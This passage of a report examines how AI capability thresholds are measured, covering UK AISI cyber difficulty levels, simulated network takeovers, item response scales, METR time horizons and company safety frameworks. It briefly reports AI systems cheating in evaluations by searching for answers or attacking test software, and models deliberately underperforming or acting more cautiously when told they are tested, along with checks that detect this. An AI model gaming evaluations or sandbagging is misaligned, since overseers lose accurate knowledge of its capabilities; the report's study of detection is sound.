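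They also point out that the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and technical expertise, which limits the danger by putting them out of reach of many attackers. This affects how to interpret a share, because the first open-weight model above a capability threshold already makes the capability available to anyone with the means to run it. A second model of the same size adds little to the danger, but a much smaller one adds a lot because it runs on cheaper machines.

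A share meant to measure spread should therefore at least separate open models from closed ones. The laboratory's results from July 2025 show why. The table uses a cutoff of 20% on both cyber tests, chosen only for illustration, and counts each model in its best mode:

| Models scoring at least 20% | Open-weight (13 models) | Closed (5 models) | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench | 1 (8%) | 4 (80%) | 28% |
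| PACEbench | 0 (0%) | 4 (80%) | 22% |

The overall shares describe neither group. They mostly reflect the laboratory's decision to test 13 open-weight models and five closed ones.

As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. This lag matters more when progress is faster. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a four-month lag would leave open models at about 70% of the closed models' performance, and an eight-month lag at half.

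The gap also varies with the task. In July 2025, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 had the highest CyBench score of all 18 models, but it scored 13.3% on PACEbench, less than a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. In version 1.5, the best open-weight model on PACEbench was Z.AI's GLM-4.7 with 16.6%, about half the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Open models seem to have been further behind on long attacks than on single puzzles, though two editions of one test are weak evidence.

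The number of models is also a poor measure of how many people use them. Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in which open models accounted for about a third of usage in late 2025. Open models made up 72% of the models that the laboratory had tested that July. Weighting each model by its use would measure spread better, but data like OpenRouter's don't include people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

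## The UK AI Security Institute's difficulty levels for cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to solve them. It measures how often the best systems succeed at each level, whereas Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI combine cyber tasks of very different difficulty into one score.

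Tasks in the top level normally require at least ten years of professional experience. No system could complete any of them before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The 73% is the success rate of a single system, not a share of systems. AISI's trend charts show only the best system so far, so the line rises when a system beats the record and otherwise stays flat. AISI had studied more than 30 systems by December 2025, but the line doesn't show how many of them could solve an expert task.

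### How a task gets its level

| Level | Who would normally have the skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years of experience in security, or a less skilled hacker for hire | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years of experience, or a specialist such as a ransomware developer | 19 |
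| Expert | A veteran with at least 10 years of experience and deep knowledge of several areas | 8 |

The task counts come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which uses 70 of the institute's 96 tasks to allow comparisons with older systems. Only eight of the 70 are expert tasks, so each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the expert score.

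Reporting each level separately makes the results less dependent on the task mix. A system that always solved the non-expert and apprentice tasks but never the others would average 61% over the 70 tasks. If AISI added 20 more non-expert tasks, the average would rise to 70%, but the scores for the four levels would stay the same.

When the US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, the person who wrote each task, or adapted it from a public competition, proposed its difficulty level (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). A cybersecurity researcher at the UK institute then adjusted the proposed levels to make them consistent. For 15 of the 47 tasks, the reviewers also knew how human competitors had done.

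A task can have different levels for different skills. In one task, the system had to break out of a restricted part of a computer's file system. The reviewers rated this task at the apprentice level for exploiting a weakness and at the non-expert level for handling networks.

These levels describe how difficult tasks are for people. As on the OECD's scales for AI, a task stays at the level experts assigned it even if it is much harder or easier for AI systems. A system can also solve a task at one level without mastering the level below. In the 2024 tests, o1 solved some apprentice tasks but failed one non-expert task in all ten attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a practitioner task but never solved more than half of the apprentice tasks.

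"Expert" is the top level only because AISI has no harder tasks of this kind. The 2024 scale had two levels above expert, for the skills of moderately resourced and well-resourced nation states. US AISI and UK AISI had no tasks at those levels because states' attacks are too sophisticated and expensive to reproduce easily in an automated test. The expert level had only two tasks at the time.

### Half the tasks or a single success

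AISI normally gives a system ten attempts at each task. It calculates the success rate for each task, then averages the rates across each difficulty level. In figures AISI published in December 2025, the best systems' average on apprentice tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. During 2025, AISI also tested the first system that could complete at least one expert task.

The level AI had reached depends on how many tasks a system must solve to qualify. In PISA, a student at a given level is expected to solve at least half of that level's tasks. By that rule, the best systems had only just reached the apprentice level. If a single success is enough, one system had already reached the expert level.

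A single success is an even lower bar here than in the Fudan study, because a system gets ten attempts at each of several tasks. With eight expert tasks, a system that succeeded once in 80 attempts would average 1.25%. A system with a true success rate of 1% would have a 55% chance of at least one success.

By April 2026, the rules no longer disagreed about the best system, since 73% is well above one half:

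| Rule | Highest level reached, December 2025 | Highest level reached, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least half of attempts succeed | Apprentice (50%) | Expert (73%) |
| Any success | Expert | Expert |

Part of the change may come from a higher limit on tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process. Evaluators usually limit how many a system can use. In the April results, the limit was 2.5 million tokens per attempt for non-expert and apprentice tasks but 50 million for practitioner and expert tasks.

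AISI also reduced the number of attempts from ten to five for newer systems. Having fewer attempts makes an average less precise but doesn't push it up or down. However, it lowers the share of tasks that a system solves at least once. At a success rate of 10%, for example, the chance of at least one success falls from 65% to 41%.

According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the main figure AISI reports from its pre-release tests is the share of tasks a system solves at least once. The December 2025 trend figures are averages over all attempts, which is a much stricter standard. In December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 46% of the apprentice tasks at least once in ten attempts. Comparing this with the 50% average from a year later understates the improvement.

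The difference between the measures depends on the system. On a small group of apprentice tasks involving operating systems, o1 and an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both solved 60% of the tasks at least once. Over all attempts, o1 still averaged 60%, while the older Claude averaged 13%.

Repeated attempts don't always help as much as the simple formula for independent attempts suggests. The US institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks in CyBench, and its average success rate was about 35%. With a 35% chance on every task, it would have solved nearly all 40 at least once. It actually solved 18, or 45%, and it solved most of those every time. Because few tasks had mixed results, the extra attempts added only about ten percentage points.

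The 73% for Mythos Preview could also come from two very different patterns. The model might always solve about three quarters of the expert tasks and never solve the rest, in which case an attacker could never break into about a quarter of similar targets, even with repeated attempts. Or it might have a 73% chance of solving each task, in which case an attacker could break into almost any similar target within a few attempts.

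### Which rule suits which threat

As with self-replication, a single success matters most when an attacker can retry unnoticed. Someone looking for a weakness in a program can run a copy on their own computer, where the program's owner can't see the failed attempts. The attacker also has to be able to tell when an attempt has worked, which US AISI and UK AISI consider easy for many of their tasks.

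Success on most tasks is a better test for attacks on a closely monitored network, where one clumsy attempt may alert the defenders and end the operation. This stricter rule is also suitable for judging whether a criminal gang could manage without skilled hackers, because the gang would need a system that can handle most of the obstacles it meets.

Some criminals don't care whom they attack. If a system succeeds against 5% of poorly defended companies, a gang that uses it against 1,000 of them can expect to break into 50. The low success rate protects any one company fairly well but doesn't prevent widespread damage, unless the remaining companies learn of the early failed attacks in time.

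### When the top level fills up

A test stops separating systems once several of them solve nearly all its tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) shows this happening with the institute's six longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

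Suppose one system's ability is three logits above the difficulty of these tasks and another's is five logits above. Their chances of success on each attempt are 95% and 99%. Over 30 attempts, the first would average about 28.6 successes and the second 29.8, a difference that chance could easily hide. On tasks whose difficulty is halfway between the two abilities, they would average about 8 and 22.

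The share of systems in the top level has the same limitation. Once every leading system is at the expert level, the share among them stays at 100% however much they improve.

AISI has dealt with the problem partly by keeping the limit of 2.5 million tokens in its long-running comparisons. The limit keeps scores low enough to show differences between systems and allows a fair comparison with older ones, but it understates what the newest systems can do.

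AISI has also built harder tests. In "The Last Ones", a system starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 computers and has to take it over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The table combines AISI's results with those in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

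| System | Results published | Average steps completed | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

By July 2026, four closed models had taken over the network at least once. The most reliable did so in seven of ten attempts, and the next in six. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the fifth model to succeed. Five models pass if one success is enough, but only two pass if most attempts have to succeed.

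Under the lenient rule, Kimi K3 passes and Claude Opus 4.6 fails, although Kimi got only one step further on average. The number of steps is more informative here because it also counts partial attacks.

A small improvement in a system's reliability at each step can also greatly increase how often it completes a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a system would need a 96.3% chance of success on each step to complete three attacks in ten. Raising that chance to 98.4% would double the result to six in ten. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative.

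AI systems are also starting to complete AISI's simulated networks. A second network, "Cooling Tower", includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but a later version succeeded in three of ten attempts. Versions of a model with the same name can therefore be at different levels.

These results show that AI can attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone has given it access. They are much weaker evidence about well-defended networks, because the simulations have no defenders who fight back and don't penalise a system for setting off an alarm. AISI expects that tests without defences will soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest systems, and it plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

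Leading systems can do well on AISI's expert tasks and still solve none at the highest level of another cyber test. The security company Irregular uses a test called FrontierCyber, in which systems attack real, current software and hardware with no weaknesses planted for them to find. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top group, "Elite". Irregular and AISI both sort tasks by predicted difficulty, so "expert" and "elite" have no common meaning.

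### Why the scores are lower bounds

Better elicitation can move a system up a level. UK AISI's engineers spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, including its instructions and its access to tools. They found that its success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model itself had not changed. A gain of that size would take a system from 45% to nearly 55%, and so into a higher level under the half-the-tasks rule.

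The token limit can matter even more. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled. In AISI's example, a system that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. At that rate, about five points per doubling, the system would reach 50% at around 650 million tokens, though extra tokens would probably stop helping at some point.

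A low token limit affects results on the hardest tasks most, because they take the most work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks were solved only when systems could use at least 10 million tokens. No system took over the network in "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. A failure at the top level may therefore mean only that the test ended too early. Newer systems also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit can make progress look slower than it is.

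AISI recommends showing how the success rate changes with the number of tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a minimum estimate of what the system can do. A flat curve is better evidence that the system has reached its limit, at least with the tools it was using.

Attackers may be able to spend more on one target than evaluators can spend on one task. At the limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average in early 2026, so five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost about $4,800. An attacker could spend the same amount on 480 attempts at a single target.

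UK AISI accepts that it may be underestimating systems' maximum capabilities. It often can't train a model further for the task, doesn't always build special tools, and doesn't give systems as much computing power as they could use. Some systems can also deliberately underperform when instructed to, though by December 2025 AISI had found no sign of them doing so uninstructed.

Scores can also overstate a system's skill, because systems sometimes cheat, such as by searching the internet for a solution or attacking the testing software. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every system the institute checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI's staff therefore read the test records before publishing results, and they know of no successful cheating in the published scores.

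## Placing AI systems and tasks on one statistical scale

The UK institute's levels depend on experts' predictions of what people would find difficult. Several research groups have instead tried versions of PISA's method, which fits a scale to the test results. The main attraction of a fitted scale is that changing the tasks should not, by itself, change the share of systems in the top level.

### How the task mix changes the share

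Suppose five systems have abilities of 0.2, 0.8, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.4 logits. The top level contains ten tasks, each with a difficulty of 1 or 2, and a system qualifies if it is expected to solve more than half of them. The easy version of the test has eight tasks of difficulty 1 and two of difficulty 2. The hard version has two of difficulty 1 and eight of difficulty 2.

The system at 1.6 has a 65% chance of solving a task of difficulty 1 and a 40% chance of solving one of difficulty 2. Its expected score is 6.0 correct answers on the easy test (8 × 0.65 + 2 × 0.40) and 4.5 on the hard one (2 × 0.65 + 8 × 0.40).

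| Ability | Chance at difficulty 1 | Chance at difficulty 2 | Expected score, easy test | Expected score, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31% | 14% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 23% | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 1.3 | 57% | 33% | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 1.6 | 65% | 40% | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 2.4 | 80% | 60% | 7.6 | 6.4 |

Three of the five systems qualify on the easy test and one on the hard test, so the top-level share falls from 60% to 20% although no system has changed. Meeting the "more than half" standard requires an ability of 1.2 logits on the easy test and 1.8 on the hard one. The systems at 1.3 and 1.6 therefore qualify only on the easy test.

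A fitted scale avoids this by converting each score into an ability before applying a cutoff. The statistician finds the ability at which the expected score equals the actual one. Six correct answers indicate an ability of 1.6 logits on the easy test but 2.2 on the hard one. If the top level begins at 1.5 logits, a system needs an expected score of 5.7 on the easy test or 4.3 on the hard one. The same two systems reach the top level on both tests, so the share is 40% either way.

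This removes the effect of the task mix but not the effect of chance. In the simple model, the standard error of an ability estimate is

standard error = 1 / √(sum of p × (1 − p) over all tasks)

where p is the system's chance of solving each task. For the system at 1.6 on the easy test, the sum is 2.3 and the standard error is 0.66 logits, so ten tasks can't reliably distinguish it from the system at 1.3. With 250 tasks in the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.13.

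The conversion also works only if the two tests share some tasks, as PISA's rounds do, or if some systems took both.

### A fitted scale for repairing software

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted the simple model to a test of cyber defence. Each of the test's 250 tasks gives a system a real open-source program in which the team planted security weaknesses. The system must find and repair them without knowing what or where they are. A repair counts only if it blocks the attack and the program still works. Eleven systems each attempted every task four times.

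The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67% of its attempts, and three others were within three percentage points of it. On a task of median difficulty, the estimated chance of success under the statistical model averages 77% for these four systems, 61% for the next two, and 42% for the remaining five. The top four are about 0.8 logits above the middle two and 1.5 logits above the bottom five.

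The model also places 66 tasks above the ability of the strongest system, meaning that system would solve each of them less than half the time. The 95% interval runs from 48 to 78 tasks, or 19% to 31% of the test. The test therefore still has room to measure stronger systems, unlike the six long tasks that the UK institute's best systems nearly always solved.

The fitted scale ranks the systems in the same order as their raw success rates because every system attempted every task. A scale is more useful when systems attempt different tasks, as when students in PISA answer different sets of questions.

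Placing systems and tasks on one scale also does not remove the need to choose a response probability. If the top level began at the task of median difficulty, six of the 11 systems would reach it under a 50% rule. Only four or five would reach it under PISA's 62% rule, because the middle group averages 61%.

### Uneven skills

The simple model describes each system with one number, which assumes that the same tasks are hard for every system. In CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed in all four attempts, but GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved. Chance would produce some of these differences, but the best system also depended on the type of weakness. GPT-6 Astra ranked fourth overall but first in cryptography, where it succeeded 79.5% of the time.

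The three systems with the highest overall success rates each solved between 193 and 198 tasks at least once. They had only 159 of those tasks in common, and between them they solved 226. Someone who can use several systems may therefore be able to do more than the best system's position on the scale suggests.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested whether one dimension is enough. They gave up to 192 language models eight safety benchmarks, which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth. For the 134 models with complete results, they estimated a separate ability on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller number of dimensions that could explain the differences between models.

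| Dimensions | Differences between models explained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 77% |

The team calls the three dimensions refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. It considers at least two of them well established and is less sure of the third. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on the benchmark of harmless ones, because they refused those too. These opposing results partly cancel out in an average of the eight scores, so "the share of safe models" has no clear meaning until someone decides how to weight these behaviours.

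This is weaker evidence against a single scale for capabilities. The benchmarks measure how models behave, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that scores on capability benchmarks usually correlate strongly. A system that is good at mathematics is usually also good at programming. A general scale may therefore be a fair summary of overall progress but still be inaccurate for a narrow skill, and many dangerous capabilities are narrow.

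### Where the difficulties come from

A scale estimated from results has no natural zero. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the average ability of their 11 systems to zero, so a system's number depends on which others they tested. The five invented systems have an average ability of 1.26 logits, and the best of them, at 2.4, is about 1.1 above that. Suppose the top level begins one logit above the average. If evaluators add a sixth system with an ability of 5, the average rises to 1.9 and the system at 2.4 is no longer in the top level, though it still solves the same tasks. AI evaluators could avoid this by repeating old tasks, as PISA does.

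The small number of systems is a harder problem to solve. PISA estimates the difficulty of its tasks from many thousands of students, but AI evaluators rarely have more than a few hundred models, many of them related. Of the 192 models in the safety study, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the estimates partly reflect which tasks are difficult for Qwen models.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked how stable their estimates were by splitting the AI models into two random halves. They chose the 25 tasks that best separated the models in one half, then measured how well those tasks separated the models in the other. On two benchmarks, the tasks kept only 28% and 38% of their discrimination. These figures rose to 68% and 76% when the team built in assumptions about which values were plausible. Discrimination also varied about tenfold between tasks on the same benchmark, and statistical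 tests rejected the simple model's assumption that all tasks discriminate equally.

Another approach is to judge a task's difficulty without using any AI results. Zhou and colleagues proposed this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (2025). *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to 18 abilities, such as working memory and understanding what other people think. For each ability, experts describe six levels of demand. At level 0, a task doesn't need the ability. Most adults could meet a level 1 demand, but only a small minority could meet one at level 5. A language model then uses the descriptions to rate thousands of existing benchmark tasks.

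Evaluators can then find the level of demand at which a system starts to fail. Prunty and colleagues compare this to knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres, which is more informative than knowing that the jumper cleared 85% of attempts at unknown heights.

Suppose a system solves 95% of tasks at level 1, 90% at level 2, 70% at level 3, 45% at level 4 and 15% at level 5. Its success rate falls to 50% at about level 3.8, which is its ability under a 50% rule. If the test has equal numbers of tasks at each level, the system's average score is 63%. Tripling the number of level 1 tasks raises the average to 72% but leaves the ability at 3.8.

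Demand levels don't depend on which systems evaluators test, so new systems can't shift them. But a description written for people may put a task at the wrong level for AI. Having one language model rate the tasks used to test others also looks circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rating model only applies criteria written by human experts, and that such ratings agree well with those of people. Unlike the OECD's experts, evaluators using this method can check the levels against data. If systems do no worse on level 4 tasks than on level 3 tasks, the descriptions are flawed.

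### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, not how long it takes the AI system. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects the system to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A system makes six attempts at each task. METR then fits the curve

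log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

where a depends on the system's ability and b is the drop in the log-odds each time the tasks become twice as long. This is an item response model in which human time takes the place of an estimated difficulty. The 50% horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are 1.39.

The choice of success rate makes a large difference. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. On the curve through those two points, PISA's 62% success rate would give about 75 minutes. If a top level began with one-hour tasks, GPT-5 would be in it under the 50% and 62% rules but far below it under the 80% rule.

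Horizons have grown quickly since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's revision of its tasks in January 2026 shows how much the estimates depend on them. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. It then measured some of the same models again:

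| Model | Old 50% horizon (minutes) | New 50% horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

With a cutoff of two hours, two of these seven models would have been in the top level before the revision and three after it, because o3's figure rose from 94 to 121 minutes. The share would have risen from 29% to 43% with no change in the models. METR attributes most of the changes in the figures to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Most of the new figures lie within the old margins of error, which were wide.

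A fitted scale is supposed to resist this kind of change, but METR's does so only partly, because METR treats tasks that take people the same time as equally difficult for AI. If the new four-hour tasks are easier for AI than the old ones, the horizons of strong systems rise. A scale that estimated each task's difficulty separately could have corrected for this, since most of the tasks stayed the same.

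Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data in this way in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Over the whole range, tasks that take people longer are clearly harder for AI, but difficulty hardly rises among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A cutoff between 2 and 30 minutes would separate systems that barely differ in ability.

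The human times are uncertain too. METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raises the horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more certain than any one system's position on the scale, but the share of systems in the top level depends on those individual positions.

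METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A time horizon measured on programming tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how well models do work whose quality is hard to check automatically.

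### Tasks that every system passes or fails

If every system solves a task, the results show only that it is easy for all of them. If none does, the results set a minimum for its difficulty but no maximum. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed both kinds of task because they show no differences between the models.

That is reasonable for comparing systems but risky for measuring dangerous capabilities, where the tasks no system can solve yet are often the most important. In CWE-bench, 20 of the 250 tasks went unsolved by all 11 systems. The four leading systems attempted each of these tasks a total of 16 times. If those attempts were independent and the four systems were equally able, 16 failures would rule out a success rate above about 17% with 95% confidence. The task would then be at least 1.6 logits above the leaders' ability, but the gap could be 2 logits or 10.

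Real attempts aren't independent, so even that lower limit implies too much certainty. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a system's attempts at one of METR's tasks either all succeeded or all failed. METR's curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at six different tasks.

At the other end of the scale, when a system solves nearly every task, its results set no clear upper limit on its estimated ability. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 stretches to 66 hours. Small technical choices also matter more for such systems. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

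### Memorised answers and hidden ability

An item response model treats a solved task the same whether the system solved it through skill or had seen the answer in training. If a system has memorised the answers to several hard tasks, its estimated ability rises, and if many systems have memorised them, the tasks appear easy.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues guard against memorisation by keeping 150 of their 250 tasks secret and publishing the other 100. Six of the 11 systems did better on the public tasks and five on the secret ones, with an average difference of 2.7 percentage points. These results show no sign of widespread memorisation. If future systems do much better on the public tasks than on the secret ones, memorisation will be a likely explanation.

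A system can also score too low because it behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received the instruction for every task, some only for one category of harm, and some only for tasks containing a trigger phrase.

The team then looked for improbable patterns of answers. A model that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones doesn't fit the curve, even if its total score looks normal. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, this check caught 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. But it caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because that model looks like an ordinary one of different ability. Comparing the result with an earlier estimate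 for the same model caught 84% of those runs, and the two checks together caught at least 94% of each kind of run.

In these experiments, the models made themselves look safer by refusing more. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a system could look safer by failing more tasks. Uniform caution changed the estimates by a median of 1.7 logits. A drop of that size would take the best of the five invented systems from 2.4 to 0.7, ahead of only the weakest. For a new system, there would be no earlier estimate to reveal the drop. The team tested only models that followed an instruction, and a model trained to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

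### What the ability is supposed to be

Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators should say what they mean by a capability before they measure it. Besides average scores and item response models, evaluators can use other models from educational testing that assume a set of separate skills. They then have to decide whether a task requires all of those skills or whether any one is enough.

For dangerous capabilities, that decision can reverse a ranking. Suppose an attack involves two skills. System X succeeds at one 95% of the time and at the other 10% of the time, while system Y succeeds at each 50% of the time. If the skills are independent, the results are:

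| What counts as capability | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two skills | 53% | 50% |
| Success at both | 10% | 25% |
| Success at either | 96% | 75% |

With a cutoff of 20%, only Y could carry out an attack that needs both skills, although X has the higher average. A single ability scale has the same flaw as the average, because strength in one skill can make up for weakness in the other.

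Jo and Wilson show that the choice also matters with real results. They tested seven open-source models on eight kinds of task and analysed the same answers in four ways. One analysis gave the models much higher scores for social reasoning than another. The first included knowledge of the world as a separate skill, so it could attribute some of the failures to a lack of knowledge instead.

One objection is that developers mainly need quick, simple scores to see whether a new model is better than the last. Another is that a test should predict real-world outcomes, whatever the underlying abilities are. Jo and Wilson accept both uses but reply that people often reuse such scores for broader claims, including about safety. They recommend repeating the analysis under other plausible theories and reporting where the conclusions differ. For a top-level share, that would mean publishing the share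 under each definition of the ability and naming the systems that move into or out of the top level.

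## Company thresholds: when one system is enough

AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks, deal with one model at a time. If a company's model crosses a capability threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company strengthens that model's safeguards, even if few other models have the capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

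### The thresholds in three frameworks

OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open up new ones. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires sufficient safeguards before a High model is released. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

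According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The wording may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

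Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyberattacks. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates could use the model in place of the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom they would otherwise have to recruit.

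Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyberattack level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026, Google also added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, including one for weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm.

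OpenAI's cyber threshold describes behaviour that testers could observe in a laboratory. Google's depends on expected harm, which also varies with the number of attackers and the quality of defences. A model could therefore cross Google's threshold without changing, if there were more attackers or weaker defences.

### From test results to a decision

A company can't directly test whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, because a realistic test would involve building one. It uses proxy tests instead, such as questions about laboratory protocols or attacks on simulated networks, and then has to judge from the results whether the model has reached the threshold.

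Google calls its proxy tests "early warning evaluations". In them, it tries to give the model the extra software and computing power that an attacker might add. For each critical level, Google also sets an alert threshold, meant to warn it if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer.

Suppose the critical level is 4 logits, models improve by 0.2 logits a month, and the company assesses them every six months. Suppose also that its tests may underestimate a model by 0.5 logits because of weak elicitation. A model could gain 1.2 logits before the next assessment, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 4 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 2.3 logits, which leaves a buffer of 1.7 logits. If progress became twice as fast, the threshold would have to fall to 1.1 logits. Google says it may test more often or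 adjust the alert thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer too small.

Anthropic's original policy called for tests that would give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The current policy uses ninefold growth a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months, and at twice the rate of progress, about five. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

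Anthropic no longer sets its tests in advance and now requires an argument, based on all the available evidence, about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its experts draft a risk report every three to six months, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what level of safeguards a model needs.

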